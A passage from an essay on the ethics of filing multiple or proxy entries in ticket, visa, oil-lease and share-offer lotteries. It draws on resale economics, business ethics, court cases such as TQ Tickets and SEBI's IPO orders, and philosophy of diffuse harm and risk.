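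When a baker puts out free samples, one per customer, the first customer may not take them all, and the people behind would have reason to be annoyed if they did. This is true even though the baker could have charged for the samples or kept them in the back, and no customer had a right to one.

Organisers who want to keep prices low can also stop resale. Bhave and Budish describe Miley Cyrus's 2007–08 tour, when tickets with a face value of at most $64 sold out in about twelve minutes and some were then offered for resale at more than $2,000. For the 2009 tour, the organisers kept prices below the market level but tied each ticket to a credit card, which the buyer had to bring to the venue. But people who can't come may then leave their seats empty. The 2012 London Olympics, where many tickets went to corporate sponsors, had large blocks of empty seats.

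### Who gains from resale

The economists Phillip Leslie and Alan Sorensen tried to measure whether resale does more good than harm. An early draft of their paper, *The Welfare Effects of Ticket Resale* (2010), combined Ticketmaster's sales records for 56 rock concerts with resales on eBay and StubHub. Buyers resold only about 5% of tickets on those two sites, at an average of 41% above face value. Ordinary fans made 46% of the resales. Resellers do carry risk, since brokers appeared to lose money on 21% of the tickets they sold, but taking a risk doesn't justify how someone gets the goods.

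Leslie and Sorensen then built a model with three stages. People first decide how much effort to put into getting near the front of the queue. When their turn comes, they buy or decide to wait, and afterwards anyone with a ticket can resell it. The researchers adjusted the model until its simulated sales resembled the real ones, then ran it again without resale.

In the published version of *Resale and Rent-Seeking*, Leslie and Sorensen (2014) estimated that resale raised allocative efficiency by 5% on average. This means, roughly, that the people who ended up with the tickets would pay 5% more for them. A third of that gain was lost to the costs of reselling and to rent-seeking, the extra effort people make to get underpriced tickets. In the draft, they had estimated a gain of only about 1%, with more than half of it lost, so the size of the benefit is rather uncertain.

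The gain didn't go to the people who attended the concerts, who were about 1% worse off in the draft's simulations with resale at its actual level than with none. If reselling had cost nothing, they would have been 17% worse off, because they would have paid much more for their seats. Brokers can resell more cheaply than fans can, and Leslie and Sorensen find that slightly more brokers than the estimated one per 250 consumers would leave concertgoers slightly better off. But if brokers were a tenth of all buyers, concertgoers would be worse off than with no brokers at all.

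None of these estimates is about extra identities. The draft's model allows each person only one transaction at each stage, and brokers do well by competing harder to get to the front sooner, like the woman with the alarm clock.

The effects of resale are easy to confuse with those of extra entries. Suppose a $20 ticket resells for $70. Maria would pay up to $40 to hear the concert, and Paul would pay up to $90. If Maria wins a ticket in the hall's draw and sells it to Paul, she makes $50 and the seat goes to the person who will pay more for it. If an evader's extra entries displace Maria, the evader sells Paul the same ticket at the same price and makes the $50 that Maria would have made.

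The defender can answer that Maria probably wouldn't sell. Leslie and Sorensen estimated that reselling cost an ordinary fan about $61, which seems to include a lot of inconvenience and reluctance. At that cost Maria would go to the concert, and Paul would stay at home unless a broker had got the ticket first, so brokers can be useful. But a broker could also be useful by finding Maria, buying her ticket for $60 and selling it to Paul for $70, which would pay Maria for the ticket instead of taking away her chance of winning it.

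The same goes for the argument that resale helps the poor. An article from the Show-Me Institute, a free-market think tank in Missouri, defends students who resell football tickets, partly because reselling gives those with low incomes a way to make money. That is a reason to let Maria sell her ticket, but it doesn't justify evading the limit, since the evader has taken the ticket she could have sold.

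Besides, Paul may be willing to pay more than Maria only because he is richer. Leslie and Sorensen mention a theoretical result by Yeon-Koo Che and Ian Gale that giving goods out at random and then allowing resale can do more good than selling them at a market price, when some people who value them highly can't afford them. This is perhaps the best argument for combining a draw with unrestricted resale. But it relies on people without much money winning some of the tickets, and they win fewer when others file extra entries.

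### Is the limit only a commercial policy?

In the Vancouver survey by Kahneman and colleagues, most people chose an auction as the least fair way to allocate football tickets, while 18% chose a lottery and 7% a queue. This was a single question from 1986, and it wasn't about entering twice. The later studies in UCLA Anderson Review also found that people like queues, but they used different questions, so they don't replicate the Vancouver result.

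The survey helps explain why a hall that cares only about money might still sell tickets cheaply and limit how many each person can buy, though it can't show that the public is right. In another experiment, Kahneman and colleagues had students at Cornell University divide $20 with a stranger, either equally or by keeping $18. Students then chose between splitting $10 evenly with another student who had divided the money equally and splitting $12 evenly with one who had kept $18. Of these students, 74% chose to split the $10, giving up a dollar to punish unfairness to somebody else.

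If customers will do that to a hall they think is unfair, the hall has a commercial reason to be fair. A limit can be both a commercial policy and a promise to customers, since the hall profits from it only because they care about being treated fairly. The popcorn rule is different. Many people enter a draw because they believe everybody has one chance, but nobody goes to a cinema because the other customers have to buy their popcorn there.

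### Why competitors may harm each other

When a new bakery opens and the old one across the street goes bankrupt, most people think the new baker has done nothing wrong. People who defend using multiple identities as ordinary competition want to excuse it in the same way, so it matters why the baker is excused.

In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), the philosopher Joseph Heath defends what he calls the market failures approach to business ethics. He argues that societies let firms compete for profit because, under the right conditions, competition lowers prices and gets goods to people who value them. A firm may therefore ruin a competitor by selling better or cheaper bread, but it should not make money by misleading its customers or leaving other people to deal with its pollution, even where the law allows it. Such profits defeat the purpose of letting firms compete.

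On this account, the new baker has a good excuse because the neighbourhood gets better bread. The evader's 49 extra forms don't produce another seat, and if everyone files extra forms, together they can waste nearly as much as the tickets are worth. Heath's account is more favourable to resale, which may do more good than harm. But as Maria and Paul show, people can get the benefits of resale without anyone filing extra entries.

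The defender might object that competitors sometimes do good by breaking other people's rules. If all the bakers in a town have secretly agreed to charge $10 a loaf, one who charges $4 helps the town's customers. Heath's account also explains this case, because the bakers' agreement keeps prices up and so defeats the purpose of competition. The hall's limit, by contrast, goes with a low price and spreads the tickets among more people. Anyone who treats the limit like the bakers' agreement has to show that it does comparable harm.

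Arthur Applbaum's *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999) is about people whose jobs set them against others, such as lawyers and politicians. Applbaum doubts that people in these roles can change what they are doing just by giving it another name. A lawyer who gets a jury to believe something false has deceived the jury, even if lawyers call it advocacy. Applbaum thinks such conduct needs a justification that the people subjected to it could reasonably accept.

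Key Investment Group says that its pseudonyms serve legitimate business needs. On Applbaum's view, that description doesn't change the fact that the firm gave a seller the names of customers who don't exist. His test is whether the other buyers could accept the practice. Boxers accept being hit within the rules of the match, but not after the bell. Similarly, people who enter a draw accept that they may lose to someone luckier. The 999 entrants can accept a draw with one entry each, but on this test, as on Scanlon's, they could reasonably reject one person having 50.

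This also explains why the woman with the alarm clock, unlike the evader, has the excuse that the rules of the queue allow what she did.

### Objecting to the limit and getting round it

Even if the limit is a bad rule, that is only a reason to want it changed for everyone. The defender still has to explain why one person may secretly ignore it while the others go on obeying it.

Suppose the hall let everyone enter as often as they liked. The couple with four children might be pleased, since they could now try for six seats without breaking a rule. The evader would be worse off, because extra entries help much less when everybody can file them. A reseller would lose even more if the hall also gave up its low price, because most of the profit would disappear, as it did in Ticketmaster's auctions. It is therefore difficult for resellers to object that the policy is pointless, since their income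 depends on it.

The couple have a better case than the reseller. They can ask the hall for an exception, and if it refuses, they can say that they object to the limit itself and would gladly see it changed for every family. But suppose they secretly open two more accounts and buy six tickets. They still have to explain why they should get an exception to parents who wanted six seats just as much, read the same limit and stayed at home.

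## Entering many real, consenting people compared with inventing entrants

How much the other parents can complain about the couple with four children depends on whose names the couple put on the two extra accounts. If they made the names up, two people have bought six tickets under a limit of two each. If the accounts belong to their two eldest children, who badly want to go, then four people have bought six tickets, two fewer than the limit allows, and the family will use them all. In that case the other parents seem to have no complaint, unless the hall sells only to adults.

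The hall may not be able to tell these orders apart, since both come from the same laptop and bank card. The important difference is who the entries represent, and four questions help to judge each one. Does it represent someone who wants the ticket and is among the people the hall set out to give a chance? Did that person knowingly agree to it? Who ends up with the ticket? Would the rules let the person named enter alone?

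| How the entries come about | Person with a claim? | Knowing agreement? | Who ends up with the ticket? | Could that person enter alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A parent enters each family member who will attend | Yes | Yes, or the parent decides for a small child | The family member | Yes, unless the hall bars children |
| Friends enter separately and agree to share | Yes | Yes | Whichever friends they choose | Yes |
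| A service enters 500 clients | Yes | Yes, if they understand the terms | The client | Yes |
| A buyer pays 500 stand-ins | Seldom | Usually | The buyer | Yes |
| Someone borrows real names without asking | Sometimes, but the entry is not for them | No | The borrower | Often |
| Someone invents names | No | No | The inventor | No |

Someone who thinks multiple entry is ordinary competition will say that none of this wrongs the other entrants, though using a person's name without asking may wrong that person. People who object to multiple entry disagree about which methods are wrong, depending on whether they object to inequality, cheating or deceit.

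### Families and couples

A parent who enters all four members of a family for one seat each is doing what the hall intended. Four people have four chances, the forms are accurate and nobody has broken a rule, so this is unobjectionable on any view. The only complication is that small children can't agree to much, but parents make most decisions for them anyway. However, a parent who enters a six-month-old to get a spare seat for a friend is only using the baby's name.

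With this method, all four entries win only about once in 10,600 draws. Organisers therefore often let each applicant ask for several seats, which gives couples an advantage.

Suppose the 1,000 people who want the 100 concert seats are 400 couples and 200 people on their own. Each person may enter once. Both members of every couple ask for two seats, and the people on their own ask for one. They request 1,800 seats altogether, so the seats run out after about 56 entries are drawn. Someone on their own has a 5.6% chance of getting in. A couple needs only one of its two entries to win, so its chance is about 10.8%. On average, about one couple wins twice, which wastes two or three seats.

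If each couple had filed one joint entry instead, there would have been 600 entries, about 60 would have won, and everyone would have had a 10% chance.

Every person in the original draw had exactly one entry, but those whose partners also entered had a better chance of getting into the concert, nearly as good as if they had filed a second entry under a false name. It would be harsh to blame the couples if the hall invited each partner to apply for two seats. They have told no lies and broken no rule, and the hall is responsible for the inequality. If the hall asked for one entry per party, as the Big Sur Marathon did, a couple who file two have cheated the people who entered alone.

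Arnosti and Bonet prove that with larger parties the results can be arbitrarily unfair, even if nobody asks for more tickets than their party needs. They also analyse a group lottery, in which applicants name everyone in their party and the organiser draws parties instead of people. A party then gains nothing by splitting up or by naming an outsider. But the organiser has to check that the people who turn up are the ones on the form, and many organisers prefer to ask only how many tickets each applicant wants. People take advantage of this by asking for more than they need. Someone planning a trip to Half Dome e-mailed one of the researchers that "It costs nothing extra to apply for 6 spots."

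### Agreeing to share

Suppose ten of the hall's 1,000 fans are friends. Each asks for one seat, and they agree to pool any tickets they win. On average they will win one, and if they draw lots for it, each still has a 10% chance of getting a seat.

But if they agree that Anna, the keenest of them, gets the first ticket, her chance rises to about 65%. This is generous if the other nine would have entered anyway, because they are giving her their own chances and the remaining 990 fans still have exactly 10% each. If the nine don't care for the band and entered only as a favour to her, the agreement is unfair, because their nine extra entries reduce everybody else's chance to about 9.9%.

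A prize that people can sell is easier to share. In the late 1980s the FCC, the US communications regulator, gave out rural mobile-phone licences by lottery. Its rules barred applicants from making partial settlements with one another or holding interests in competing applications. According to RCR Wireless's *FCC GRANTS RSA PERMITS ONCE CALLED LOTTERY SCAM*, a firm called The Cellular Corporation prepared thousands of applications in 1988 and 1989, and applicants connected with it signed "risk sharing" agreements to improve their chances.

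If ten of 1,000 applicants for a licence agree to split it equally, each swaps a 0.1% chance of the whole licence for a 1% chance of a tenth of it. This changes neither their average gain nor the other applicants' odds, so it is hard to object that the pool reduces anyone's chances, at least if its members would all have applied separately. But sharing reduces the risk for each member, which presumably persuades more people to apply, and that lowers the others' odds.

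The charge of cheating is stronger, because the FCC had a rule against such deals. An FCC judge found in 1992 that the firm and its brokers had set out to get round it. The FCC later agreed that the applicants had broken the rule on partial settlements but granted 19 of the applications anyway.

### Five hundred clients and five hundred stand-ins

The hall's draw starts with 1,000 fans again, each asking for one ticket. A form-filling service then signs up 500 more people who would like to hear the concert but would never have got round to applying. Each pays $2 and keeps any ticket they win. With 1,500 entries, everyone has a 6.67% chance of winning. The clients win about 33 tickets between them, so about 33 of them go to the concert.

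Suppose a broker instead pays 500 people $2 each to enter and hand over any ticket they win. None of them wants to go. There are again 1,500 entries, so each of the original 1,000 fans has the same 6.67% chance, but this time the broker gets all 33 tickets that the paid entrants win.

The clients reduce the original fans' chances exactly as much as the stand-ins do, but the fans can't complain about the clients, who are more people who want to go. The service gives 1,500 people one chance each, while the stand-ins leave 1,000 people with one chance each and give the broker 500.

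This comparison best supports the equal-chances view. That view explains why the broker wrongs the other fans and the service doesn't, even though the hall receives the same number of real names in both cases. The cheating view leads to the same conclusion if the limit applies to people, because each client has kept to it, while the broker has used other people to get round it. The service would be cheating if the hall required people to fill in their own forms, though breaking that rule alone wouldn't give any client an extra chance.

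Deceit describes this less well than it describes inventing entrants, because each stand-in exists, agreed to enter and signed their own name. They have lied only if the form has them state, or at least imply, that they want the ticket for themselves. The prosecutors of Hunter and Smith said that buying a ticket did imply this, but an organiser could easily run a draw in which entering didn't.

The broker bargained with 500 adults for chances at the hall's tickets, which reduced the chances of 1,000 people who were not part of the bargain. That is a reason not to treat this as ordinary competition, even if the bargain was fair to the 500 adults, who are each $2 better off.

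### Signing a form for a drink

The US government has faced both kinds of business in the same lottery. From about 1960, the Interior Department drew lots for leases to look for oil and gas on some federal land. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Applicability of Anti-Lottery Laws to Simultaneous Oil and Gas Leasing Procedures* (1980) says the aim was to distribute leases fairly and efficiently, with one entry per person for each parcel. An entry cost $10, and the first year's rent was $1 an acre. Winners could sell their leases, sometimes for hundreds of thousands of dollars.

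Haspel (1985), in *Drilling for Dollars*, reports that by 1980 middlemen were approaching people in bars or by post. In return for a drink or a small payment, a person would sign a blank entry form and another form giving up any winnings. An oil company could then order, say, 20 entries on one parcel and 50 on another, and the middleman would fill in the parcel numbers. Timber barons had done something similar in the nineteenth century, using multiple filings to collect far more land than the 160 acres the government allowed each homesteader.

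At the same time, "filing services" were entering paying clients, who kept any leases they won. Haspel considers this a less direct challenge to the rules but thinks it caused ordinary people more trouble, because some services charged several times the cost of filing or "guaranteed" that their clients would win.

Any winner was free to sell a lease to an oil company after the draw. One objection to people selling their rights before it is that they got so little for them. Haspel notes that by charging so little for entry, the government gave up revenue and shared it out as a windfall among the applicants. A man who signed an entry in a bar passed his share to a middleman for a beer, probably without knowing what it might be worth. One winner in Wyoming reportedly sold a lease for $5 million.

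That complaint belongs to the man in the bar, though, and he would have no grounds for it if he knew the odds and got a good price. The other applicants object that he would never have applied unless someone had recruited him, and recruiting people in bars lowers their odds. Selling a lease after the draw doesn't change anybody's odds.

Suppose the broker pays 500 of the hall's original 1,000 fans to hand over any tickets they win. There are still only 1,000 entries, so the other 500 fans still have a 10% chance each, and the broker can expect 50 tickets. The paid fans have done much the same as Maria did when she sold her ticket to Paul, but they sold earlier and for less.

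The remaining 500 may well resent a broker with 500 chances, but it is hard to name anything the broker has taken from them. The hall has a better complaint, since it wanted the tickets to reach many people, and if it banned such deals, the broker has also cheated. Still, buying chances from people who wanted tickets seems much less bad than filling the draw with people who didn't. US resellers who buy accounts from strangers are probably closer to the middlemen in the bars, since few of those strangers would have tried to buy the same tickets.

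Services can also enter a real client too many times. Someone who signs up with three services has three chances, as does a worker whom three employers register in the same visa draw. Each service may believe it has filed the client's only entry, in which case the client is at fault if they know the rule.

### TQ Tickets

TQ Tickets, a family firm in Norfolk, England, used nearly every kind of identity in the lower half of the table. Maria Chenery-Woods, who called herself the Ticket Queen or let others call her that, ran it with her husband Mark Woods, her sister Lynda Chenery and Lynda's former husband, Paul Douglas.

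According to ITV News' *Norfolk tout Maria Chenery-Woods dubbed the Ticket Queen jailed over fraudulent trading*, the firm kept a file of more than 100 identities for buying tickets from sites such as Ticketmaster, including those of a 10-year-old, a dead relative and some people who had never existed. The judge said the firm had also "corrupted" students and other young people into buying tickets for it. Between June 2015 and December 2017, it bought 47,000 tickets using 127 names, or about 370 per name, and sold more than £6.5 million worth of tickets on resale sites.

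The students were real and presumably agreed, and each could have bought a ticket to keep. The child might have enjoyed a concert but wasn't going to one. The dead relative, like the invented customers, couldn't have used a ticket. These differences didn't matter to the fans who missed out, because every ticket went to the firm.

Consent matters mainly for the sake of the people whose names are used. A child of 10 can't meaningfully agree to become a ticket tout's customer, and a student who does agree may be helping with a crime. Whether the other entrants lost out unfairly depends on whether each entry was for someone who wanted the ticket and would get to keep it.

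In 2024 Chenery-Woods and Douglas admitted fraudulent trading, and a jury convicted Woods and Chenery. The judge sent Chenery-Woods to prison for four years and Douglas for two years and five months. Woods received a suspended sentence of two years and Chenery one of 21 months. In January 2026, ROCU, the British police network against organised crime, announced that the court had ordered Chenery-Woods to pay £995,278 and Woods £1,972,552. If they didn't pay within three months, Chenery-Woods faced a further four years in prison and Woods seven and a half. Investigators put the couple's total benefit at about £9.8 million, and the part that Chenery-Woods hasn't paid remains a debt.

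The case doesn't show how a court would treat a firm that used only willing students. National Trading Standards' *Ticket tout family guilty of online ticket fraud* (2024) reports that TQ also sold tickets it didn't have, invented seat numbers for them, and sometimes sent customers empty envelopes to make it look as though it had posted something.

It is also unclear how many of the sellers the firm had fooled. Complete Music Update's *Ticketmaster incentivised TQ Tickets' touting operation, says former employee in fraud trial* (2024) reports that Chenery told the jury Ticketmaster knew about the business and encouraged it. A court report on Nordot quotes the judge as accepting that some resale sites, and possibly some original sellers, were complicit, but adding that this "provides no mitigation". Even when a willing student bought from a seller who knew about the scheme, the firm still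 got more than its share of the tickets.

### A visa broker in Togo

The difference between helping people to enter and using them is often less clear than this. *The Fixer* (Piot and Batema, 2019) describes the work of Kodjo Nicolas Batema, a broker in Lomé, the capital of Togo, who enters people in the US diversity visa lottery. Charles Piot, an anthropologist, followed the business for years, and Batema is both his subject and his co-author.

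Other brokers charged about $3 to fill in the online form. Batema did it for free, took the applicants' photographs himself, and travelled to schools in the north of the country where no broker had been before. In return, he kept the right to "treat" winners' files, which meant arranging the paperwork and the money. He signed up more than 1,200 people in autumn 2005, and six of them won the following year.

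Up to this point, his applicants are people he represents, each with one entry, and none of the millions of other applicants has grounds to object.

In 2017 a lottery winner still needed about $1,750 for the embassy interview, medical examination, documents and flight, which was more than a year's starting pay for a Togolese civil servant. So Batema would look for a sponsor, often a Togolese living abroad or an official who wanted to send a son or daughter to the US. The sponsor paid the winner's costs, and in exchange the winner married the sponsor's relative before the interview, because a winner's husband or wife can get a visa too.

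These marriages give other applicants grounds for complaint, because the US selects more people than it has visas for. La Nación's *Noticias del Uscis* (2026) reports that for the 2026 lottery the US selected about 129,500 people, including spouses and children, from 20.8 million entries, for some 52,000 visas. Someone who marries a winner only to get a visa may therefore take one that another selected applicant was waiting for. Piot doubts that American consuls can tell which Togolese marriages are real, and some of the arranged ones did become real. But where both partners regard the marriage as a way to buy a visa, the buyer has bypassed the draw altogether, which wrongs other applicants more clearly than anything about the 1,200 forms.

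It is also uncertain how much the winners had agreed to. Applicants signed a contract giving Batema control of their files before they knew whether they had won or what a win was worth. Brokers bought and sold the files, and Batema once paid about $2,000 for one and sold it to a sponsor for about $3,000. Some sponsors were much worse than brokers. One woman who had paid the costs of two of Batema's female clients kept them under guard in her hair salon in St. Louis. One of the clients managed to telephone Batema, and he got them released.

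Batema's hold over clients seems to have depended partly on their not knowing the results. Around 2011 the US began giving applicants a confirmation number online when they applied, instead of notifying winners by post. That year he had no winners of his own and had to buy files from other brokers, presumably because applicants could now check the results themselves.

Piot thinks Batema was both helping people and making money from them, which seems right. One way to judge how far he was using them is by what he stood to gain from the draw itself. A service that charges 500 clients $2 each earns $1,000 whoever wins, while one that takes half of every winner's gain has, in effect, a half share in 500 entries. If it takes nearly all of the gain, it is using its clients as stand-ins for itself.

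Batema knew he had a stake of this kind. He called it playing the odds, and said he could live for a year if 1% of his applicants won. But a winner who passed the interview went to America, whereas a stand-in in the oil lottery received a drink. In this respect Batema was more like the service than the middlemen, at least until he sold the place beside the winner.

The lottery's future is in doubt. The US failed to open registration for 2027, and Rahman (2026) reports in *Green Card Update* that an appeals court suspended an order to reopen it on October 29.

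### Paying to enter

A paid service still favours people who can pay, even if every client understands the terms and keeps the whole prize.

*Bushfalling to No Man's Land* (Goodman, 2016) describes an office in Yaoundé, the capital of Cameroon, with a banner inviting passers-by to "play and win here with the professionals". A man with a laptop entered them in the visa lottery for a fee. The customers had no better chance of winning than somebody who filled in the form alone. But the fee allowed people without a computer or a digital photograph to enter, and those who couldn't afford it were worst off. An organiser can reduce this disadvantage by making the form easier or by offering free help, as Batema did for his own reasons.

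Selling extra entries would be different, because people could then buy better odds. A later Office of Legal Counsel opinion on the oil leases, *Legality Under Anti-Lottery Laws of Amendments to Simultaneous Oil and Gas Leasing*, warned of serious legal difficulties if new rules for multiple entries favoured whoever was willing to pay the most.

However, money could already buy a better chance in another way, because the limit was one entry per parcel and there were many parcels. Haspel quotes a filing service's advertisement that asked for at least $2,650 to take part. Suppose each parcel attracts 1,000 applicants. Someone who can afford to enter for only one parcel has a 0.1% chance of a lease, while someone who enters for 100 has about a 9.5% chance of winning at least one. The richer applicant has kept to the limit without lying. If that is unfair, it is because the government counted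 entries separately for each parcel.

Paid help matters more in a first-come, first-served sale. A service with fast software, or an AI agent working for thousands of clients at once, could buy every ticket before anyone without such help could complete a purchase, even if each client were a real fan buying one ticket. The organiser would be largely at fault for allocating tickets by speed.

### People who would not have entered

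The other worry is that services bring in people who would not otherwise have applied. In October 1981 the Interior Department raised its entry fee from $10 to $75, and applications fell from about 5 million a year to 1.2 million. Haspel says that officials attributed most of the drop to the filing services. If they were right, most of the earlier applications may have been prompted by advertising.

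Batema had some sympathy with the view that these people counted for less because they hadn't cared enough to apply on their own. He had entered the visa lottery every year since the mid-1990s without winning, and complained that the winners "seem to have barely given the United States a second thought".

But a lottery isn't meant to pick the keenest entrants. A pupil in northern Togo who learned of the draw from Batema had as much reason to want a visa as a student in Lomé who lived above an internet café and saw its banners every October. If both are eligible and both want to go, the student has no grounds to complain that the pupil's entry worsened the odds, which were better only because the pupil hadn't heard of the draw.

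Raising the cost of entry to keep out services that enter many people also keeps out some of the people the organiser meant to include. In 1984 the Interior Department began asking applicants to send the first year's rent, an average of $1,500, with the form. It refunded the losers after the draw. Applications fell by another two-thirds, to fewer than 400,000. Those who still applied had much better odds, but they had to be able to put up the rent in advance.

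## Whether a loss spread over thousands of entrants counts

In the hall's draw, the evader's 49 extra entries cut everyone else's chance of a ticket from 10% to 9.53%. Most of the people who lost would have lost anyway, and usually nobody can tell which of them would have won. The evader might therefore argue that nobody has grounds to complain. If a million people had entered, the extra entries would have had no noticeable effect on anyone's chance.

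### Victims nobody can name

Suppose a thief steals five of the hall's 100 tickets the night before the draw, so the hall can draw only 95 winners. Each of the 1,000 entrants now has a 9.5% chance, almost exactly what the evader would have left them. The theft has still taken something from the fans, even though nobody will ever know which five people would have won the missing tickets.

The evader's extra entries take an average of 4.67 tickets from the other 999 entrants, as worked out earlier. This is their expected displacement, the average number of people who go without a ticket because of them. It is a better guide to the damage than the half-percentage-point drop in each entrant's chance of winning, because each entrant either gets a ticket or doesn't. The loss is spread over all 999 people before the draw, but afterwards four or five of them have each lost a whole ticket.

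The hall can name those people only if it has kept a list of all the entries in random order, but deleting the list wouldn't make the evader's conduct any better. A person also doesn't have a complaint just because they are easy to name. The woman with the alarm clock, for example, pushes one particular buyer out of the first 50 in the queue, and that buyer has no grounds to object.

The other entrants' expected loss doesn't by itself show that the extra entries are wrong, because the evader gains as many tickets as they lose. Someone who cared only about the total benefit might not mind, and might even be pleased if the evader sold the tickets to keener fans. The thief and the evader both show that a loss can be real when nobody knows whose it is, but the objection to it needs another basis, such as the equal chances the entrants were promised.

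### Very small amounts

If a ticket is worth $50 more than its price, the drop in each entrant's chance of winning is worth about 23 cents. A bank clerk who took 23 cents from each of 999 accounts would have stolen about $230. None of the customers would bother to complain, but most people would still think the clerk had done something wrong.

Philosophers have worried more about harm that many people cause together. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that very slightly increases the current in every victim's machine. No victim can feel the difference one press makes, but all the presses together leave the victims in agony. Parfit thought each torturer still acts wrongly, because each press is one of a set of acts that together do terrible harm.

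Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, thought such cases were less strange than they look. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens whenever 25 have sold. A customer who buys one will probably change nothing, but has one chance in 25 of triggering an order for 25, so on average each purchase adds one chicken to the butcher's orders. Kagan argued that the torture must work similarly, since at some point one more turn of the dial would change what the victim said about the pain.

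Julia Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, calls these situations contexts of "collective impact", where what happens depends on whether enough people act in a certain way. Nefsky disagreed with Kagan in a reply, arguing that pain can go from mild to severe without any particular turn of the dial making the difference, because there is no sharp line between the two. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) defends a position close to Kagan's. On this view, either many turns each make the pain slightly worse or a few make it much worse, and the average effect per turn is about the same either way.

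Most of this dispute doesn't arise with the draw. An extra entry has about a one in ten chance of winning, and if it wins, somebody else almost certainly loses a whole ticket. This is like the butcher's order, except that the odds are known. If what matters is the chance of winning, each extra entry lowers the other entrants' chances by an amount anyone can calculate.

Parfit's point matters most when many people each cheat a little. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 entrants file a second entry. With 1,500 entries in the draw, the 500 people who filed only one each have a 6.67% chance, and together they win about 33 tickets instead of 50. Anyone who filed twice can truthfully say that withdrawing one entry would raise an honest entrant's chance by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. But together the 500 second entries keep about 17 honest people out of the concert. Divided evenly, that is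 a thirtieth of a ticket for each person who filed twice.

The average loss per entry can misstate the effect of one extra entry if there are enough spare tickets. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, rejects the argument from expected effects that Kagan and others rely on, partly because a business with plenty of spare stock may not respond to one customer at all. A popular draw has no spare tickets, but if only 60 people want 100 tickets, one of them can file 40 extra entries without keeping anybody out.

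### Whether a lower chance is itself a loss

All this treats a chance as important because of the ticket it might bring. Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, went further and argued that exposing people to a risk can harm them even if nothing comes of it. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, quotes her claim that "agents have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks". She also argued that people generally prefer to have a chance of a benefit, and that thwarting that preference leaves them worse off. If Finkelstein is right, and if her argument extends from interests as basic as health to a seat at a concert, the evader has harmed all 999 other entrants.

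Rowe disagrees and gives an example. Adam is sitting on a park bench. Without his knowledge, Beth has pointed a gun at him and connected it to a lottery machine with 20 balls, so that it will fire if number 13 comes up. Suppose a perfect predictor says that 13 won't come up. Someone who heard the prediction and was looking after Adam's interests wouldn't pay anything to remove the risk. Rowe concludes that the risk itself doesn't make Adam worse off, although Beth has clearly acted wrongly.

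In the hall's draw, someone with the same foresight would pay up to $50 on behalf of each displaced entrant to have the extra entries deleted, and nothing on behalf of anyone else. The example is less fanciful here, because a computer may pick the winners from a starting number that somebody has already chosen. If so, the result is fixed once entries close, though nobody knows it yet.

The legal philosopher Stephen Perry has made a similar objection to counting risk as harm. According to a summary in the law journal *Lex Loci* (2013), he argues that if causes settle everything in advance, someone with full information could say from the start who will be hurt and who won't, which leaves no separate harm of being at risk. Finkelstein replies that this matters only if bad outcomes are the only harms that call for compensation, which she denies. Negligence law seems to support Perry's view on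 this point. *Unrealized Torts* (2002) argues that the law imposes a duty to avoid injuring people, rather than a duty to avoid putting them at risk.

Perry's own account of harm makes it hard to say that even displaced entrants are harmed. In *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, Perry (2003) holds that harming people requires making some interest of theirs worse than it was before, not just preventing them from doing better. He discusses Joel Feinberg's example of a model whom somebody locks up on the day of a beauty contest that would have won her a million dollars. She is no poorer than she was the day before, and neither is a fan who would have won a ticket but for the evader. Feinberg thinks the model has still been harmed, because she would otherwise have been richer.

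Judging harm only by comparing a person's position before and after an act also gives an odd result for chances. Someone who entered on Monday might say that their chances fell when the evader's forms arrived on Tuesday, while someone who entered on Wednesday never had the better chances to lose. It would be strange if only the Monday entrant could complain. But Perry doesn't think the law compensates only for harm, so on his account a displaced entrant might still be owed something.

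### Fifty entries and no ticket

In about one draw in 170, none of the evader's 50 entries wins, and the other entrants get all 100 tickets. The evader hasn't kept anyone out of the concert in that case, because the same 100 people would still be at the top of the hall's list if it crossed out the 49 extra entries.

Judged by expected displacement, the evader still acted badly, because anyone who files 50 entries can expect to keep four or five people out. But nobody was actually worse off, just as nobody is injured when a drunk driver gets home safely. Finkelstein's view implies that all 999, including the 100 who are going to the concert, lost something when their chances fell. It is hard to see what the winners lost, though they might understandably be angry, as a runner might be after winning a race that a rival had tried to fix.

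On the equal-chances view, all 999 have a complaint, because they ran a much bigger risk of losing than the evader did, whatever the outcome. They also have one on the cheating view, because someone can cheat without gaining anything. On the deceit view, the evader lied to the hall, but the lie didn't change who got the tickets, so the other entrants can add little to the hall's complaint. This case is easiest for people who see multiple entry as ordinary competition, because if even displaced entrants have no complaint, people who lost nothing don't either.

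If someone steals a fan's raffle ticket the day before the draw and the ticket doesn't win, the fan ends up no worse off than if they had kept it. But they had a right to that chance, and the thief took it. If the hall's entrants had a right to equal chances, the evader has done something similar to them. The evader seems to have wronged the other 999 without harming them, a possibility that Rowe leaves open. That is a good reason to keep the evader out of next year's draw, but not to pay anyone compensation. As Rowe notes, many people think that victims of wrongdoing are owed compensation only if they were also harmed.

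When the evader does win, some people probably are owed something, and the difficulty is finding them.

### Small investors in India

In the early 2000s, when an Indian company first sold shares to the public, it had to reserve some for small investors, defined as those applying for no more than 100,000 rupees' worth, or 50,000 under an earlier rule. Small investors usually had better odds of getting shares than large ones. Between 2003 and 2005, operators got reserved shares in 21 offers by applying through thousands of accounts in false or borrowed names. They then moved the shares into their own accounts, and their financiers sold most of them on the first day of trading.

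SEBI, India's securities regulator, first acted over shares in Yes Bank. According to SEBI's *Order In the matter of Yes Bank Ltd* (2005), an investor called Roopalben Panchal was entitled to at most 150 shares. Another 6,315 accounts received 150 shares each and passed all 947,250 to her. Of these accounts, 6,221 had the same address as her sister.

SEBI's *In the matter of IPO irregularities* (2011) describes 15,000 fictitious investors whose names were made by combining each of 1,000 first names with 15 surnames. Panchal said that a brokerage had created the accounts and that she had thought they were genuine. SEBI still held her and five others liable and ordered them to give up 241 million rupees, plus half that amount in interest. The group appealed the order.

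SEBI's order *In the matter of investigation into Initial Public Offerings* (2006), which an appeal tribunal later set aside, said that genuine investors had lost their "rightful opportunity" to get shares. The regulator then asked a committee under D. P. Wadhwa, a retired Supreme Court judge, to work out who these investors were and what they should receive. IndiaCorpLaw's *Compensating Investors* (2009) reports that the committee finished in December 2007, two years before SEBI published the findings.

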